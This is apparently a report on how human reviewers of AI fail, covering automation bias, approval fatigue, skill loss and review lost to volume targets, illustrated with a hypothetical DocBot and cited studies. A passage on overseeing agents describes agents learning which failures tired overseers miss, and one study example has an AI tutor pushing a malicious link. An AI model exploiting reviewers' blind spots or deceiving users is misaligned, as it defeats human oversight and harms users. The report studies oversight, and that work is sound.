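In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether a rule could identify when people should overrule an AI. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering expert knowledge, fact-finding, understanding long texts and spotting deceptive behaviour by AI assistants. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. Three to five people also answered each question. The 420 participants were paid online workers who had experience evaluating AI and could search the web.

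The researchers tested rules that used the people's answer when the AI reported low confidence, in some versions only if the people were more confident. They dropped 300 questions on which the AI was almost perfect, tuned the rules on 40% of the rest, and tested them on the remaining 952. The AI scored 68.9%, the people's majority answer scored 49.9%, and the best combination scored 69.3%. The gain of 0.4 percentage points is about four questions, and a study of this size had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the real gain could easily be zero.

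In 8.9% of cases, the AI was wrong and the people were right, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have scored about 78%. The rules missed nearly all of this possible improvement because the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong. On the questions about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. This is worrying because deception is one of the problems organisations most want reviewers to catch.

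#### Help that mostly led people to the AI's right answers

Xu and colleagues then tried two ways of helping people with 191 questions on which the AI was least confident, and reported results for 122 of them. In the first, 46 new participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. They scored 38.3% on average, compared with 28.4% for people without help and 37.7% for the AI.

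Most of this improvement came from questions the AI had answered correctly, where people's scores rose by 17.4 points. Where the AI was wrong, their scores rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. People still adopted one of its wrong suggestions 61% of the time. If each person's answer had replaced the AI's, *f* would have fallen from 57% to 39%, and *r* would have risen only from 19% to 25%. An *f* of 39% would be disastrous for DocBot. Here it did no harm overall because the AI was wrong on 62% of these questions, so people had few correct answers to spoil.

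In the second method, the model split each question into about nine parts and gave people the parts it was unsure about. This seemed to help with questions that required looking up several facts, but it failed on all 17 questions about deception. In one of these, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model split the conversation into ten questions about weeds, plants and keeping cats away, none of which addressed whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

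Most of the study's participants weren't experts in the subjects of the questions, and newer models outperform the small AI model it used. Doctors would probably correct more errors in their own field, as they did in some of the seven medical studies, but a stronger model would leave them fewer errors to correct, so it's unclear which way the result would shift in a hospital. The study does show that even when people and an AI make different mistakes, there may be no one who can tell in time whose answer to use.

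### Counting the same evidence twice

Even experts are bad at combining their own judgement with an AI's. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists an AI's predictions, patient information that the AI didn't have, both, or neither. The patient information improved their diagnoses on average, but the AI's predictions did not. Yet the AI on its own did better than about three-quarters of the radiologists, according to Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*.

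Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent evidence, even though they and the AI often relied on the same information.

An example from Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, shows how much it can matter whether a doctor and an AI rely on independent evidence. A disease affects one person in 1,000. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has examined a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both flag it on the basis of independent evidence, the chance rises to 83%. If both are reacting to the same shadow on the same scan, the second flag adds nothing and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor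 who treats the AI's flag as separate evidence in that case will be far too confident.

#### When double-counting wastes what the doctor knows

Amin and colleagues turn this into a general model of a doctor and an AI estimating a quantity, such as how much a patient's kidney function will decline. Each bases its estimate on equally informative clues, some of which they share. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the doctor already has. The model assumes that the doctor knows how accurate the AI is but wrongly believes the two estimates are independent.

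Suppose general knowledge about patients is worth 20 clues, and the doctor has noticed 20 more about this patient. DocBot has the same general knowledge and 30 clues about the patient, 15 of which the doctor has too, so λ is 0.5. The model's formulas give the expected squared error of each estimate, which is easiest to compare as the number of independent clues that would make an estimate equally accurate:

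| Who makes the estimate | Accuracy, in clues |
|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 40 |
| Doctor with DocBot, counting shared clues twice | 49 |
| DocBot alone | 50 |
| Doctor with DocBot, allowing for the overlap | 52 |

The doctor knows five things that DocBot doesn't and could use them to improve on its estimate, but loses that advantage by double-counting. The doctor does much better with DocBot than without it, but the hospital would do slightly better using DocBot alone, which is the same pattern as in the experiments.

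When the doctor already has more than half of the AI's clues, a weak AI can make the doctor less accurate. If DocBot had only ten clues, eight of them shared, the doctor's accuracy would fall from the equivalent of 40 clues to about 38. In the model, a person who allows for the overlap never does worse with the AI than without it, so the harm comes entirely from how the person uses the information.

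Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, the AI alone will eventually outperform the AI-assisted person. This follows from their assumptions, but their model leaves out some reasons for keeping the person. For example, the AI in the model never develops a fault, and all errors of the same size are equally harmful. More hopefully, the model also implies that training or better displays could help people allow for the overlap. Moehring, one of the radiology researchers, told Wharton Human AI Research that a slightly weaker AI could sometimes produce a better team if it relied on information the person doesn't already have.

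### Remove the override, restrict it or keep it

One response to this evidence is to take the human out of the decision. Most of the experiments suggest that when an AI is much more accurate than its reviewers, letting them override it freely lowers accuracy. Each percentage point lost means ten more wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid their mistakes, it is best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

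A reviewer kept in case the system goes wrong, which is the usual justification, can still reduce accuracy overall. By the formula, a doctor who corrects 25% of errors and spoils 5% of correct diagnoses improves accuracy whenever DocBot's error rate is above one in six. Suppose a fault raises the rate to 40%. The doctor would then correct 100 errors in every 1,000 cases and introduce 30, a gain of 70 correct diagnoses, compared with a loss of 20 when DocBot is working normally. If the review didn't get the fault fixed any sooner, DocBot would have to be faulty more than 22% of the time for the review to improve accuracy overall. A safety officer who watches for drift could get the fault fixed without needing the power to change every diagnosis.

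A second option is to keep the override but make it harder to use. Suppose a second doctor has to agree to each override, and approves 20 of the 25 that are right and 15 of the 45 that are wrong. Accuracy rises to 90.5%, slightly above DocBot's own, and the second doctor has to look at only 70 cases in 1,000. If the second doctor tends to make the same mistakes as the first, more of the wrong overrides will get through. Alternatively, the hospital could accept an override only if the doctor names a fact that DocBot didn't have, such as an allergy missing from the record. This would address double-counting directly, but it would also block overrides from doctors who can see that a patient is very ill but can't yet say why, and those may be the overrides the hospital most wants.

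The hospital could also restrict which cases reach a doctor. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, and made less effort when the AI seemed confident. The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases this way, as showing people the prediction added almost nothing. The policy depends on the AI's confidence predicting its accuracy, which it did not do for the deception questions in the study by Xu and colleagues. A hospital would need to check this separately for the errors it most wants to avoid.

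Others would keep the override for reasons that have little to do with average accuracy, such as giving patients someone who can hear an appeal. These reasons can justify some loss of accuracy, but anyone who relies on them should know how large the loss is. In the first example, it was 20 correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients. If the purpose is to hear appeals, the hospital could let doctors override DocBot only when a patient asks for a second look. If 50 of the 1,000 patients asked, and the doctor judged their cases no better or worse than other patients' cases, the expected loss would be one correct diagnosis instead of 20.

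## Why reviewers miss errors and lose skill

The override formula treats the share of errors that a doctor corrects as fixed. In practice, that share depends on how closely the doctor looks and how well they could do the job alone, and working with DocBot may weaken both.

### Accepting wrong advice

Reviewers show automation bias when they approve a system's output despite having evidence in front of them that should have stopped them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the best-known experiment, which Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had simulated them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the system,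 and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers got more than half of the second group wrong. But the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The experiment therefore shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but it doesn't measure how often this happens at work.

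Later studies have also found the effect, though its size varies a lot. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it.

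Advice from language models can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from mid-2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

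Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped, only that it didn't make them immune. The display may also matter. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with ChatGPT-5.1, warning cues raised doctors' scores by 7.6 points.

Some of this may be ordinary deference to advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or a human expert.

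A reviewer who agrees with a wrong output may have made the same mistake without it. In a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93 of them (78%). In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Only the other 12 were right answers that turned wrong, so the 78% figure overstates automation bias.

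Some doctors show little sign of deferring to AI. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* cites a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on it. In contrast, participants in the paper's own pilot study, mostly nurses, accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though they trusted them less than the right ones. In a trial under real clinical conditions, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment and those of doctors who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison could easily miss a few copied errors.

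In the seven medical studies that Campagner and colleagues collected, doctors working with a stronger AI lost accuracy mainly by keeping their own wrong answers. The same people can also show automation bias and accept the AI's wrong answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians 16 skin-disease questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw the answer and sources from an AI system called CORA and could change their minds. They kept their wrong answer in 61 of the 171 cases where only CORA was right, and gave up their right answer in 17 of the 48 where only they were right (both rates are just over 35%). Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, still below the roughly 87.5% that the study's counts imply for CORA alone.

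### Seeing the answer first

A doctor who reads DocBot's diagnosis before seeing the patient may ask only the questions it suggests. This is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The doctor may examine the patient carefully and still never consider another illness.

Anchoring can persist even as evidence against the first answer accumulates. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly labelled as highly or barely sensitive to a medicine. The physicians received feedback after each treatment but struggled to learn from it that all the patients were equally sensitive.

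Showing several possible diagnoses may not prevent anchoring. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists who saw a ranked list of five diagnoses gave the top diagnosis 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for those who saw a single answer or step-by-step reasoning. These percentages come from very few cases, because each format was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases, and not always the same ones. The result is a reason to test lists before relying on them, but not to ban them.

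Whether reviewers see the AI's opinion before or after forming their own may matter less on average than the theory suggests. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses in either order. However, an average over mostly good advice could hide harm in the cases where the advice was wrong.

### Looking only where the system points

People who monitor a reliable system for long periods tend to stop checking it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises an influential 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey attributed this to how people divide their attention. People with several tasks attend less to whatever seems to be working well on its own, especially under a heavy mental load. A doctor with a full waiting room may therefore skip a check they would make on a quiet morning.

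The loss of attention is especially harmful when the system fails to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark as evidence that nothing was there. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately chose a set of cases with many AI errors. But the result matters for DocBot, because a doctor who checks each of its diagnoses can still miss an illness it leaves out.

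The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites older flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time when they could have checked the information needed to avoid them.

### One error in 20, then one in 500

Suppose a doctor reviews 50 of DocBot's diagnoses a day, spends ten minutes on each, and finds half the errors. DocBot is wrong once in 20 cases. Then an update reduces its errors to one in 500.

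| | One error in 20 | One error in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the doctor meets | 5 every two days | 1 every ten days |
| Review time for each error found | 7 hours | 167 hours |
| Chance that 100 approvals without reading let no error through | 0.6% | 82% |
| Chance that a diagnosis with a certain warning sign is wrong | 51% | 4% |

Before the update, the doctor finds an error most days and keeps learning what DocBot's errors look like. Afterwards, the doctor needs about a month of full-time work to find one. A doctor who approves 100 cases unread will probably face no consequences, and may conclude that reading them was unnecessary.

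The last row assumes that a warning sign, such as a laboratory result that doesn't quite fit, is 20 times as common in wrong diagnoses as in right ones. If one diagnosis in 20 is wrong, a diagnosis with the sign is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. If one in 500 is wrong, a doctor who sees the same sign and lets the diagnosis stand will be right 96% of the time. Psychologists call the tendency to miss rare targets the prevalence effect. Even a diligent doctor may notice the sign and reasonably expect it to mean nothing.

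Experiments rarely use error rates as low as those of a very good system. Dratsch and colleagues showed each reader 12 errors in 40 mammograms. At a rate of one error in 500, they would have needed about 6,000 mammograms. Cancers are also much more common in many experiments than in practice. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), half of the women had cancer, whereas ordinary screening in a large Swedish trial found about five cancers per 1,000 women. Frequent errors may have made readers in these experiments more alert, so reviewers of a very good system could do worse.

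The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise. Developers tend to fix obvious mistakes first, because users report them. Anyone could catch an early DocBot diagnosing pregnancy in men, but a later version might confuse two diseases with the same symptoms and cite a real guideline for the wrong one.

Chanda and colleagues found signs that such errors can sway reviewers. When CORA was wrong and physicians had started with the right answer, they kept it in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of CORA's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The study did not randomly assign convincing sources, so physicians already inclined to accept CORA's answer may have read its sources more generously. Still, the difference is large, and hospitals would normally ask a vendor to provide sources.

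Patients are still no worse off with the better system. In 1,000 cases, the old DocBot makes 50 errors and the doctor catches 25, leaving 25. The new one makes two, so at most two remain. The danger comes if a fault later pushes the error rate back up to one in 20 while the hospital is relying on a doctor who has stopped looking for errors.

### Less effort with a better tool

Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, goes further and argues that a better AI can make the final decisions worse. In the paper's model, a recruiter can either accept the AI's recommendation or make the effort to find the right answer, and does the latter only when the chance that the AI is wrong is high enough to justify the effort. Suppose that threshold is 10%. If the AI is right 85% of the time, the recruiter checks everything and gets every decision right, but if it is right 92% of the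 time, the recruiter checks nothing and gets only 92% of decisions right.

This depends on the recruiter being better than the AI when trying hard. If careful checking found the right answer only 90% of the time, accuracy would be at most 90% with the weaker AI and 92% with the stronger one. Dell'Acqua assumed perfect checking to simplify the mathematics, but when a system outperforms its reviewers, the conclusion depends mostly on that assumption.

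Dell'Acqua tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, solely on mathematical ability, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy, measured against the applicants' real test scores. Recruiters had either no AI or one that was right about 75%, about 85%, or 100% of the time, and those with an AI knew its accuracy. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI and followed its advice more often.

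The evidence that this made their decisions worse is much weaker. In the critique *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) calculates from the paper's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the stronger one. The difference between the two AI groups was statistically significant only on a measure that also counted the recruiters' confidence. The stronger AI alone would have scored 85%, so Collins suggests that the recruiters using it relied on it too little. Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, partly because the two groups read differently worded descriptions of their AI.

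The finding about effort has held up better. In the later fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, people also put in less effort when the AI seemed confident. This matters for the hospital mainly if its doctors can catch errors by trying harder. Many of the recruiters would have done better by accepting the AI's advice.

### The sixtieth permission request

An AI agent that writes software may ask for permission to read a file, run a test, install a package and run the test again. After approving 59 such requests, the programmer expects the next one to be safe too. If the sixtieth is to delete a folder containing the only copy of a customer's data, the programmer may approve it before reading to the end.

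*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls this approval fatigue. It differs from missing a rare target because each request interrupts the person and requires a response, and the quickest way to get back to work is to approve. Approving sixty requests a day at five seconds each takes five minutes, but properly understanding them might take two minutes each, or two hours in total.

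Programmers also use shortcuts instead of reading the code. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save time and usually work, but they fail if the agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover the faulty code.

The direct evidence on approval fatigue is thinner than the evidence on wrong advice. Mitchell and colleagues draw partly on developers' accounts, including one from a developer who found that the approval process made the work "stultifying". A rise in automatic approval, like the one among experienced users of Claude Code, could come from fatigue or from well-founded trust. Researchers could distinguish the two by varying how many harmless requests people see before a harmful one.

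### Skills that fade

In the cases so far, reviewers know how to find the error but don't look for it or act on it. Reviewers who work with the system for long enough may also lose the skill to find errors.

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, when they were regularly using AI for other patients, they did so in 22.4%. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' characteristics.

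Other explanations are possible, because nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI arrived, from 795 to 1,382, so a heavier workload could have caused the fall (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Further published objections, listed by Margondai and colleagues, are that the patients differed before and after, and that the study didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths.

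Doctors also seem to have been no worse at finding the most serious growths. Among patients with at least one growth, the average number of advanced ones that doctors found rose from 0.22 to 0.28, according to The Hospitalist. Overall detection of growths fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts, so one unusual centre doesn't explain the result. The study is a good reason to look for the same effect elsewhere, but it can't show that the doctors lost skill. They may instead have searched less patiently, which would be easier to reverse.

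A 2014 study cited by Margondai and colleagues found that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, work out what had failed and decide what to do next. Reviewers need the same abilities that weakened in these pilots. A doctor might still examine a patient well but be slower to realise that DocBot's diagnosis doesn't fit the findings.

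Practising a skill less because of a tool doesn't always do harm, however. People worried about calculators too, but two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that they improved pupils' skills. A calculator still leaves the person to decide what to calculate, whereas a language model can also take over the reasoning. It is still unsettled whether this difference matters.

Evidence from programmers is mostly indirect. A 2026 review by Margondai and colleagues found industry usage data and programmers' self-reported concerns, but no study that could show AI causing a loss of skill. Research cited by Mitchell and colleagues describes developers becoming "cognitively distant" from the code they had to review, which made even simple problems hard to find and fix. It also found that experienced programmers relied too heavily on AI when they worked in an unfamiliar language, though this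 wasn't skill loss, since they had never had the skill.

### Skills that never form

A junior lawyer learns what a contract should contain partly by drafting bad ones and having a senior lawyer correct them. The World Economic Forum article raises the question of what happens to a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI drafts instead. An experienced lawyer would lose practice, but a beginner might never learn to notice a missing clause, since nothing on the page draws attention to it.

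Wrong advice has misled beginners the most. In the mammogram experiment, when the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers rated only a fifth of the images correctly, compared with nearly half for very experienced readers. If that gap comes from years of reading scans unaided, a hospital whose trainees always see DocBot's answer first may end up with senior doctors who review like today's beginners. Some of the gap could instead exist because better readers are more likely to stay in the profession. No study described here has followed trainees long enough to find out.

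The hospital might not notice for years, because its current senior doctors trained before DocBot. The trainees' work would look good too, since most of DocBot's answers are right. A short course on AI's weaknesses is unlikely to replace the missing practice. The doctors in Pakistan had taken one, and wrong advice still lowered their scores.

### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues combine these problems when they argue that, with AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer." An agent produces plans, actions and records faster than a person can follow, so the overseer increasingly approves work instead of thinking it through. This leaves the overseer with less attention and practice, and so less able to judge the next request.

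They then suggest the decline could reinforce itself. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired overseers approve whatever comes with a smooth, confident summary, training may reward agents for producing such summaries, which would make further careless approvals more likely. An agent might also learn which failures its overseers tend to miss.

Their position paper presents no new data. It combines good evidence that people accept wrong advice with weaker evidence that long use of AI erodes skill. The evidence on skill comes partly from a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. Margondai and colleagues note that the study had only 54 participants and that a published comment has since documented problems with its analysis. The feedback loop is an inference, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential".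 It would occur only if developers treated approvals as a sign of good work without checking whether anyone had reviewed the work.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent acts and the person has to keep up, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. People did better in experiments that gave them feedback, which suggests that some adaptation is possible, at least where mistakes come to light quickly.

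The argument also doesn't separate the effects of overseeing from those of no longer doing the work. A doctor who handed every diagnosis to DocBot and reviewed none of them would also lose practice, perhaps faster. To separate the two, a hospital could follow two groups of reviewers for a year, have one group also diagnose some patients unaided each week, and test both on the same errors. If only the group without that practice got worse, the cause would be lost practice, which a change to the rota could fix. If both got worse, Mitchell and colleagues would have much stronger evidence that oversight itself makes reviewers worse.

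## How volume and targets reduce the time for review

Even a skilled and attentive reviewer needs time, and the organisation decides how much they get. Suppose a group of hospitals uses DocBot to diagnose 400 patients a day, and a doctor needs 12 minutes to examine each diagnosis properly. Examining them all would take 80 hours a day. The group has four reviewers who can each spend six hours a day on this, or 24 hours in total. If they review every diagnosis, they have an average of 3.6 minutes for each. The group would need 14 reviewers to give each diagnosis 12 minutes.

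### What gives way

If the group doesn't hire ten more doctors, something else has to change:

| What gives way | Result |
|---|---|
| The queue | Reviewers finish 120 diagnoses a day, so after 20 working days 5,600 are waiting |
| The depth of review | Every diagnosis gets 3.6 minutes |
| The share reviewed | 120 diagnoses a day get a full review and 280 get none |
| The volume | The hospitals use DocBot for only 120 patients a day |

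Patients complain about queues, and managers notice when volume falls. But reviewers can check a smaller share of cases, or check each one less thoroughly, without anyone outside the review team noticing, so these are probably the easiest things to give up.

Which of those two does less harm depends on how doctors find errors. Suppose doctors catch half of the errors in a 12-minute review. If the number they catch is proportional to the time they spend, they catch 15% of DocBot's errors with either a short look at everything or a full review of 30%. But if they need the first three minutes to open the record and read the patient's history, a 3.6-minute review leaves 36 seconds for checking instead of nine minutes, and they catch only about 3% with the short look. If most of the errors that doctors can catch are obvious at a glance, they catch more with the short look at everything.

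Delays also begin well before the work exceeds the reviewers' capacity. In the simplest textbook model, one reviewer handles cases that arrive at random and vary in length. The average wait is *t* × *u* / (1 − *u*), where *t* is the average review time and *u* is the share of the day the reviewer is busy. With 12-minute reviews, the average wait is 48 minutes if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and almost four hours at 95%. Keeping reviewers constantly busy therefore creates a long queue, which gives managers a reason to ask for faster reviews.

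### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence on how volume and targets affect review in practice comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of an unnamed mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their productivity within 12 months by using AI, the kind of target that competitive pressure encourages. The measure was the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can review before it is merged, or added to the main version. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

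The company reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-authored. He and colleagues compared developers before and after they began using AI, and estimate that a developer's own use of AI raised their output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, so AI may or may not have caused it.

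The total number of changes rose 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. The share of changes with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Applying those shares to the growth in volume shows what happened to every 100 changes' worth of work:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
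| A person approved silently | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| All changes | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the total number of changes grew much faster than their comments did, and the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without comments roughly doubled per reviewer. The median length of a change also rose from 35 lines to 61.

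He and colleagues call a review substantive if it includes a written comment. This is only a rough guide to whether anyone examined the change on its merits, because a reviewer can read every line and have nothing to add. Better code probably doesn't explain any drop in comments, since AI-authored changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

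The first effect was longer waits. The time from first commit (the first saved piece of work) to merge rose during 2025, until the slowest tenth of merged changes took at least 66 hours or so. This threshold fell in early 2026 because fewer changes went through the slow queue for human review. For changes on which a person commented, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the rise in volume.

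The study covered one company, which was unusually keen on AI and set no limit on what its engineers could spend on it. Automated review spread through the company at about the same time as the target, so the study can't separate the effect of the target from that of the new tools. Human review declined for all changes, and AI-authored changes were no less likely to get a human reviewer than other changes by the same author in the same month.

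### Did the code get worse?

The share of the company's changes that were reverts, meaning changes that undo an earlier one, fell slightly. It should have risen if human review had been catching many serious errors and nothing had replaced it. People who submitted AI-authored changes were more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week, but they were also more likely to open a new feature there, by almost the same amount. They seem to have been busier in general, without spending a larger share of their effort on repairs.

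He and colleagues interpret these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That interpretation is reasonable, and it casts doubt on the assumption that every lost human review lets errors through. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. The earlier human reviews may also have caught few errors, or AI may have made fewer.

But a revert happens only after someone notices a problem. Security holes that nobody has exploited yet don't cause reverts, nor does code that works today but will be hard to change next year. The researchers had no records of outages or reported defects. They also note that a growing number of changes dilutes the share that are reverted. If a company goes from 10 reverts in 1,000 changes to 20 in 3,100, the share falls from 1% to 0.65%, even though reverts have doubled. At the company in the study, reverts per developer rose an estimated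 1.4 times with AI use, while changes rose 1.8 times. Bug fixes rose 2.6 times, but the records can't show whether the bugs were old or came from the new code.

Review also teaches colleagues how each other's code works. If that stops, the harm may not appear until the author leaves and someone else has to repair the code. A count of fixes within two weeks would not include those later repairs.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) traced fixes more closely and found that changes by AI agents were fixed more often than changes by people. It followed merged changes in popular open-source projects for 30 days, looking for later fixes to the same files. It used a language model, tested against human judgements, to decide whether each fix repaired that change. Among changes from the first half of 2025, 3.7% of those by AI agents had such a fix, compared with 2.3%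 of those by people. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

Both rates are low, and the agents were older than most used at the company. The study also can't show that lighter review was the cause, because the agents may have made more mistakes or taken on different work. Still, the study is a reason not to treat the company's flat figures as proof that the lost reviews were worthless.

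### Review on GitHub

Much open-source software is on GitHub, where anyone can inspect the code and the discussion of each change. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 proposed code changes (pull requests) written by AI agents for fairly popular projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and 16% had visible human participation.

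The 61% figure makes agent-written code look more neglected than it was. Duma and colleagues counted a change as unreviewed if nobody commented on it, which includes silent approvals. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about half of all changes got a silent approval and no human comment. The figure also has no human comparison. When Duma and colleagues looked only at repositories that had changes from both agents and people, the gap nearly disappeared:

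| | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Changes examined | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Any recorded review | 71% | 65% |
| A person took part | 30% | 31% |
| Reviewed by people alone, as a share of reviewed changes | 8% | 25% |

Agent-written changes were slightly more likely to get a review. By subtraction, about 74% of the agent-written changes in the other repositories had no recorded review, so the headline figure largely reflects where agents were working. Some of those repositories may belong to a single developer with no colleague to ask for a review.

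The kind of review did differ. Review by people alone, without an AI reviewer, was much less common for agent-written changes than for human-written ones. About a quarter of people's comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Such a comment doesn't show whether the person read the code carefully. Not all the remaining comments are substantive either, because the researchers' category for human review includes "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

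The decision to merge is even less informative. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected 364 merged agent-written changes by hand for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* In 79% of them, they found no sign that a reviewer had asked for a revision or edited the code. Reviewers had done one or the other in 29 of 49 changes by GitHub's Copilot, but in only one of 167 by OpenAI's Codex. The difference may be due as much to the projects that used each agent as to the agents themselves.

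### Automated reviewers

At the company with the doubling target, the share of changes with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. An automated code reviewer is an AI system that reads a proposed change and posts comments that, for example, point out a missing test or suggest replacement code. It can respond within seconds and has no six-hour limit, so it removes the capacity problem if its reviews are good enough. Late in the study, the company also began approving some changes automatically.

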